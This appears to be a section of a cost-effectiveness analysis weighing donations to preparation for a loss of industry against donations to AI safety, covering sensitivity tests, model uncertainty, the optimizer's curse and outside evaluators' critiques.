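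Money for AI safety achieves little if making AI safe turns out to be easy or hopeless, while money for preparation is wasted if industry keeps running or nobody follows the plans. Because these conditions differ, splitting the money makes it less likely that all of it is wasted, but does not increase the expected good. Splitting matters more if preparation is most useful when safety work has partly failed, for instance after an AI system attacks the grid and people regain control.

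Disagreement over values gives groups another reason to split their money between the two causes. Trustees of a foundation who disagree about how much future generations matter may find it easier to agree to fund both than to choose one. A person with mixed views can also split their money, but if they can put weights on those views, they could add up the weighted benefits and fund the cause with the larger total.

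None of this gives a small donor much reason to split a gift. If donors have already spent $1 million on preparation, another $10,000 lowers the value of the next dollar there by only about 1%. Unless the two causes are within about 1% of each other in expected good per dollar, the donor does more expected good by giving everything to the better one. This holds even if the donor is unsure which is better, since they can still compare expected values. A donor with $1 million may have more reason to split, because giving it all to preparation would double total spending there and halve the value of the next dollar.

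What matters to a small donor is how all donors' combined giving is divided. Large funders have put nearly all their money into AI, so a small donor who wants a better overall balance should give only to preparation, while one who thinks AI safety is still the better use of the next dollar should give only to that.

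## How far the result survives uncertainty about the models

In both published models, the next dollar does more good spent on preparation than on AI safety in at least about 99% of simulated runs. Denkenberger and colleagues also checked how wrong their inputs would have to be to reverse this ranking. Their check suggests that errors within the ranges they chose are unlikely to reverse it, but it doesn't cover errors in the ranges themselves or in the structure of the models.

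### Seven bad inputs, or four

The check set one input after another to its pessimistic end (the 5th or 95th percentile, whichever is worse for preparation) until AI safety came out ahead on the mean value of the next dollar. This took seven inputs in the poll model and four in the Sandberg model.

| Input | Poll model | Sandberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $70 million | $5 million (as printed) |
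| Protection period | 10 years | 5 years |
| Chance of a worldwide loss, per year | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Chance of losing a tenth, per year | 0.1% | Not moved |
| Long-term value lost, worldwide loss | 3% | Not moved |
| Long-term value lost, loss of a tenth | 0.03% | Not moved |
| Harm prevented, worldwide loss | Not moved | 1% |
| Harm prevented, loss of a tenth | 3% | Not moved |
| **Preparation compared with AI safety after these changes** | **0.72 times as good** | **0.64 times as good** |

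The $5 million is almost certainly a misprint for $150 million. Sandberg's range for the cost runs from $5 million to $150 million, and the low end favours preparation. Moving the other three inputs cuts the ratio from 20 to about 1, so a cost of $5 million would raise it again, not lower it to 0.64. A cost of $150 million lowers it to about 0.8, which is close enough to 0.64 given that the published 20 is rounded. The matching table in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* also uses the high end for Sandberg's version. The count of four therefore stands, though three inputs are enough to bring the two causes roughly level.

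If each of the four inputs had a 5% chance of being that bad or worse, and they were independent, all four would be that bad only once in 160,000 cases. The real chance of a reversal is much higher. Many milder combinations would also reverse the result, and one person chose all the inputs in the Sandberg model, so if he was too optimistic about one he may have been too optimistic about several. The test also starts from the comparison that most favours preparation. For the average dollar in the Sandberg model, AI safety already wins on the mean with the inputs unchanged.

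The test did not vary the AI inputs, because the Oxford Prioritisation Project had already discussed the uncertainties in that part of the model. But the value of AI safety is more uncertain than the Sandberg model's estimate of the value of preparation, so the test leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

The number of inputs that must change to reverse the result also depends on how wide their ranges are. In the food paper, a reversal took three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's, which the paper attributes partly to Sandberg's narrower ranges. An expert who gives narrow ranges will tend to get a result that looks more robust, whether or not the confidence is justified.

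Denkenberger and colleagues did not repeat the test for the share of runs that preparation wins, but the formula used earlier to reproduce those shares gives a rough answer. Preparation wins about two-thirds of the runs if cost, protection period, yearly chance, long-term loss and harm prevented are all at the pessimistic ends of Sandberg's ranges for a worldwide loss, and the next dollar is still worth 70 times the average. The mean is easier to reverse because a few extreme runs greatly raise the average for AI safety. Within Sandberg's ranges, the case for spending the next dollar on preparation is therefore quite strong.

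### Ranges that may be too narrow

In his evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Bates called the method of counting inputs clever but thought it made the authors look more certain than they should be. In one version of the food model, reversing the result involved lowering the yearly chance of nuclear war from an estimate of about 0.7% to 0.0048%. Bates replied that nobody can rule out a true figure below 0.0048%. A conclusion that holds until five inputs reach the ends of their ranges could still fail because of one input whose true value lies far outside its range.

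Even a perfectly calibrated range from the 5th to the 95th percentile misses the true value one time in ten, and people's ranges are often too narrow, as the tournament forecasts of AI progress suggest.

Bates would have preferred a threshold analysis, which finds the value at which a single input changes the answer. The table gives these break-even values for the Sandberg model, using medians and assuming a worldwide loss of industry. At each value, preparation and AI safety would each be the better use of money in half the runs.

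| Input | Sandberg's range | Break-even, average dollar | Break-even, next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worldwide loss, per year | 0.05–0.15% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| Protection period | 5–50 years | 3.5 years | 18 days |
| Long-term value lost | 5–10% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 1–5% | 0.5% | 0.007% |

For the average dollar, every break-even value lies outside Sandberg's range, but none is far outside it. The long-term loss is the most worrying, because the evidence on recovery makes a loss of one to a few percent easier to defend than 5–10%, and the break-even value of 1.6% falls within that lower range. Someone who accepts all of Sandberg's other numbers could therefore reject the full programme because of this one.

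The result for the next dollar survives much larger errors in the assumptions. To reverse it through their useful life alone, radios and leaflets would have to be useful for only 18 days, which nobody would argue. To reverse it through the long-term loss alone, a worldwide collapse would have to remove less than one part in 4,000 of humanity's potential. Believing that requires near-certainty about recovery, and about the values and institutions that would follow it. However, most of this margin comes from the assumption that the next dollar is worth 70 times the average.

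### Recalculating the Sandberg model

Errors in two inputs multiply, so moderate doubts about both can matter more than a large doubt about one. The cases below are illustrations, not new estimates. Each changes the median of one or two inputs and keeps the spread of the results the same.

| Change to the Sandberg model | Next dollar: runs won by preparation | Average dollar | Last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
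| None | 99% | 74% | 45% |
| Protection lasts five years | 97% | 56% | 27% |
| A worldwide collapse removes 0.1% of long-term value | 74% | 12% | 3% |
| Both of these | 56% | 5% | 1% |
| AI safety removes 20 basis points per billion dollars instead of 2 | 93% | 37% | 14% |
| Preparation prevents 10% of the harm | 99.9% | 90% | 69% |

Five years of protection is the appropriate assumption if transformative AI arrives by the early 2030s. By itself, this assumption hardly affects where the next dollar should go. The shorter protection period divides the value of preparation by only three, whereas assuming a long-term loss of 0.1% divides it by about 70.

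With both changes, preparation beats AI safety for the next dollar in about half the runs, assuming donors have spent only $100,000. If they have spent $1 million, logarithmic returns make the next dollar worth a tenth as much, and preparation wins about 20% of the runs. A less pessimistic calculation, which keeps the average value of the remaining $49 million at its published level, makes the next dollar worth 12.5 times the average instead of 70 times, and preparation wins about 28%. Either way, a donor who expects both fast AI progress and a good recovery should prefer AI safety.

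The result could also change in the other direction, as the last row shows. If trials found that untrained people could follow the instructions well enough for preparation to prevent 10% of the harm, even the last dollar of the $50 million would beat AI safety in most runs. That 10% is still only a quarter of the 40% in the poll model.

The poll model's result is harder to change. If both of its long-term losses were a hundred times smaller, at about 0.16% for a worldwide loss and 0.13% for the loss of a tenth, preparation would still beat AI safety in 91% of the runs for the next dollar, 57% for the average dollar and 36% for the last. This is partly because the model starts from high values, and partly because its results are spread over a factor of several thousand, so preparation wins many runs even when its median is lower. The wide spread makes the shares look steady, but it reflects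 uncertainty about the answer, so a donor should not treat that steadiness as extra support for preparation.

### If the model itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model has the right structure and that only its numbers are in doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what follows if it doesn't. When an expert calculates a probability, the result is the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

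**P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)**

Their main example is a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it does, the total chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They also cite the real case of a particle collider near New York, which relied on a safety argument for five years before two other researchers found a gap in it.

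The same formula lowers very high probabilities. Let X be the claim that the next dollar does more good if spent on preparation, which has a 99% probability in the Sandberg model. Suppose a reader thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound, and would give X even odds if it isn't. The probability of X is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or just under 75%. With a 20% chance that the model is sound, the probability of X is about 60%. It could fall below the chance that the model is sound only if the reader were sure, or nearly sure, that AI safety is the better use of money whenever the model is unsound. That would be too harsh, because a flawed model can still reach the right conclusion, and some of this model's flaws make it understate the case for preparation. For example, it ignores the possibility that preparation would make leaders more willing to shut down a rogue AI.

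Sandberg co-wrote both this argument and the 2021 study. The study's abstract includes the caveat that model and theory uncertainty would probably lower its confidence figures, but gives no estimate of how much.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. A theory can be wrong in a way that nobody at the time could have corrected, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because he did not know about radioactive heating. The doubtful theory here is that anyone can predict how an action today will affect humanity over millions of years. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* treats such prediction as its largest source of uncertainty. Most consequences of any action cannot be foreseen, and unknown events over such a span could outweigh anything a donor does now.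 The paper suggests reducing the problem by modelling a future of less than 1,000 years. The doubt also applies to AI safety, though perhaps less strongly, since preventing extinction has a more predictable long-run effect than improving survivors' institutions.

A model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15, because their model left out the decay of one form of lithium. The comparison between preparation and AI safety has omissions that could matter as much. It treats the two dangers as independent, assumes that preparation can only do good, and fixes in advance how returns change as spending rises. Its structure has also changed, since an early version of the food model counted only a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a later version added other kinds of lasting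 harm. Hanea, another of the Unjournal evaluators, pointed out that the food paper had not tested any alternative structure.

Calculation errors are common too. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found mistakes in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use. Building the models in two programs would catch many such mistakes. It would not catch the use of a normal distribution that lets the number of AI researchers fall close to zero, because both programs would contain it. The misprinted cost and the two different values for Sandberg's loss from a smaller collapse suggest that nobody checked every number in the published paper.

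According to Ord and colleagues, the best remedy is a second, independent argument for the same conclusion, so that one can still hold if the other is wrong. The poll and Sandberg models provide little of this protection because they share a structure, a model of AI safety and a group of authors. Buhl's estimate for pilot projects in resilient foods is more independent, but it concerns a different programme and is only twice the 2021 midpoint for AI safety.

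### Why uncertain options tend to look best

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that a very rough estimate that comes out enormous is more likely to contain a large error than to reflect an enormous opportunity. On this view, a donor who thinks in expected values would be mistaken to reason that if preparation is 5,000 times as good as AI safety when the poll model is right, then even a 10% chance that it is right leaves preparation 500 times as good.

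*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. In the paper's illustration, reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a typical error of one unit. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. An option usually comes out highest because its estimate was much too high.

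For the same reason, options with larger errors in their estimates rank first more often. Suppose a donor compares ten well-studied health charities with ten speculative projects, and all twenty are equally good. The highest estimate will probably belong to a speculative project, because those estimates are spread more widely. Preparation for industrial loss and AI safety both look vulnerable to this effect, so the correction has to apply to both. Each came to donors' attention partly because its estimates were so high, and the existential-risk community chose AI safety from many speculative causes, with no trials to test the choice.

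The usual correction starts with a prior, which is a judgement, made before seeing the estimate, of how good such an option is likely to be. The final figure is a weighted average of the prior and the estimate, and the estimate gets less weight the larger its likely error. GiveWell compares this to choosing a restaurant. Three reviews averaging five stars are weaker evidence than 200 reviews averaging 4.75, so a sensible ranking moves the first restaurant's rating further towards that of a typical restaurant.

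Cost-effectiveness estimates differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts, so it makes sense to average their logarithms. If R is the estimated ratio of preparation to AI safety and R₀ is the ratio expected beforehand, the corrected ratio is

**R^w × R₀^(1−w), where w = 1 ÷ (1 + (error ÷ prior spread)²)**

The error and the prior spread are standard deviations, measured in factors of ten. The prior spread describes how much such causes really differ from one another, and is one factor of ten in the table. An error of the same size gives w = 1/2, and an error of a factor of 100 gives w = 1/5.

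| Prior ratio and size of error | Sandberg model, average dollar | Sandberg model, next dollar | Poll model, next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (ratio of midpoints) | 4.5 | 310 | 8,700 |
| Equal to AI safety, error of 10 times | 2 | 18 | 93 |
| Equal to AI safety, error of 100 times | 1.4 | 3 | 6 |
| A tenth as good, error of 10 times | 0.7 | 6 | 29 |
| A tenth as good, error of 100 times | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

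These priors are illustrations. The Sandberg model's ranges imply an error of about ten times in the ratio, without counting any doubt about the model's structure. The poll model's ranges imply an error of nearly 30 times, so the rows with the smaller error understate its uncertainty. A prior of a tenth might suit someone who thinks that large funders looked at many causes and had good reasons to pass over this one.

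The correction reduces the largest estimates most. Before it, the next dollar looks 28 times as good in the poll model as in the Sandberg model. With a 100-fold error, that gap shrinks to a factor of two, and neither model supports a ratio in the hundreds. If the prior treats the causes as equal, preparation stays ahead, but by less. AI safety comes out ahead on the next dollar only if the reader starts out sceptical of preparation and also expects very large errors.

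GiveWell's version can be much harsher. It uses normal distributions with a prior centred on zero, so a claimed benefit of X with an error as large as X is adjusted to slightly less than 1/X, and larger claims count for less. That is reasonable when a stranger threatens to harm trillions of people unless given five dollars. It seems too severe here, because causes plausibly differ by factors of ten or more.

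Nobody knows the right prior, which is the method's weakness. GiveWell gives the example of a beer-rating site whose list of top beers changed dramatically when it changed the strength of its prior. A donor can more easily reduce the estimate's error than find the right prior. If a trial of the instructions cut the error from a factor of 100 to a factor of ten, the estimate would count for half of the answer instead of a fifth, whichever cause the new evidence favoured.

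### The Unjournal's three evaluators

The most detailed outside criticism of this approach is The Unjournal's review of the food paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Much of it also applies to the industry paper, which has the same four authors, almost the same AI model and the same way of testing robustness.

| Evaluator | Field | Overall rating out of 100 | Methods | Relevance to global priorities |
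|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bates | Cost-effectiveness analysis | 40 (range 20–60) | 50 | 90 |
| Anca Hanea | Risk and decision analysis | 80 (range 60–90) | 70 | 85 |
| Scott Janzwood | Science policy | 65 (medium confidence) | Not rated | 80 |

All three thought the question was very important, but they disagreed more about how well the paper answered it. Hanea found the paper clear and its discussion of uncertainty good, but said that many modelling choices went unexplained and that she had no experience with catastrophic risk. Janzwood considered himself unqualified to judge the methods, so his rating of 65 is weak evidence about whether the numbers are right. Bates, the specialist in this kind of analysis, gave the lowest rating. His opinion isn't decisive, but on the cost-effectiveness method it deserves more weight than an average of the three ratings would give it.

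Janzwood also declared a conflict of interest, since Sandberg was a friend and former colleague who had sat on his doctoral committee. He also discussed the conflict of interest in the paper itself, as three of its four authors were associated with ALLFED. He thought such self-advocacy was common and partly unavoidable, because people who know a neglected subject well enough to analyse it usually work on it, and he considered the paper's disclosure sufficient. Disclosure does not reduce the bias, but leaving out the insiders' survey answers, as Bates suggested, would at least measure it.

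Bates accepted the paper's broader point that fragile food supplies are a source of existential risk, but not its claim about the best use of money. He thought its sound parts could not make up for the weak survey, the missing discount rate, the low cost estimate and the choice of AI safety as the comparison. He concluded that the paper alone did not justify moving money from AI safety to resilient foods.
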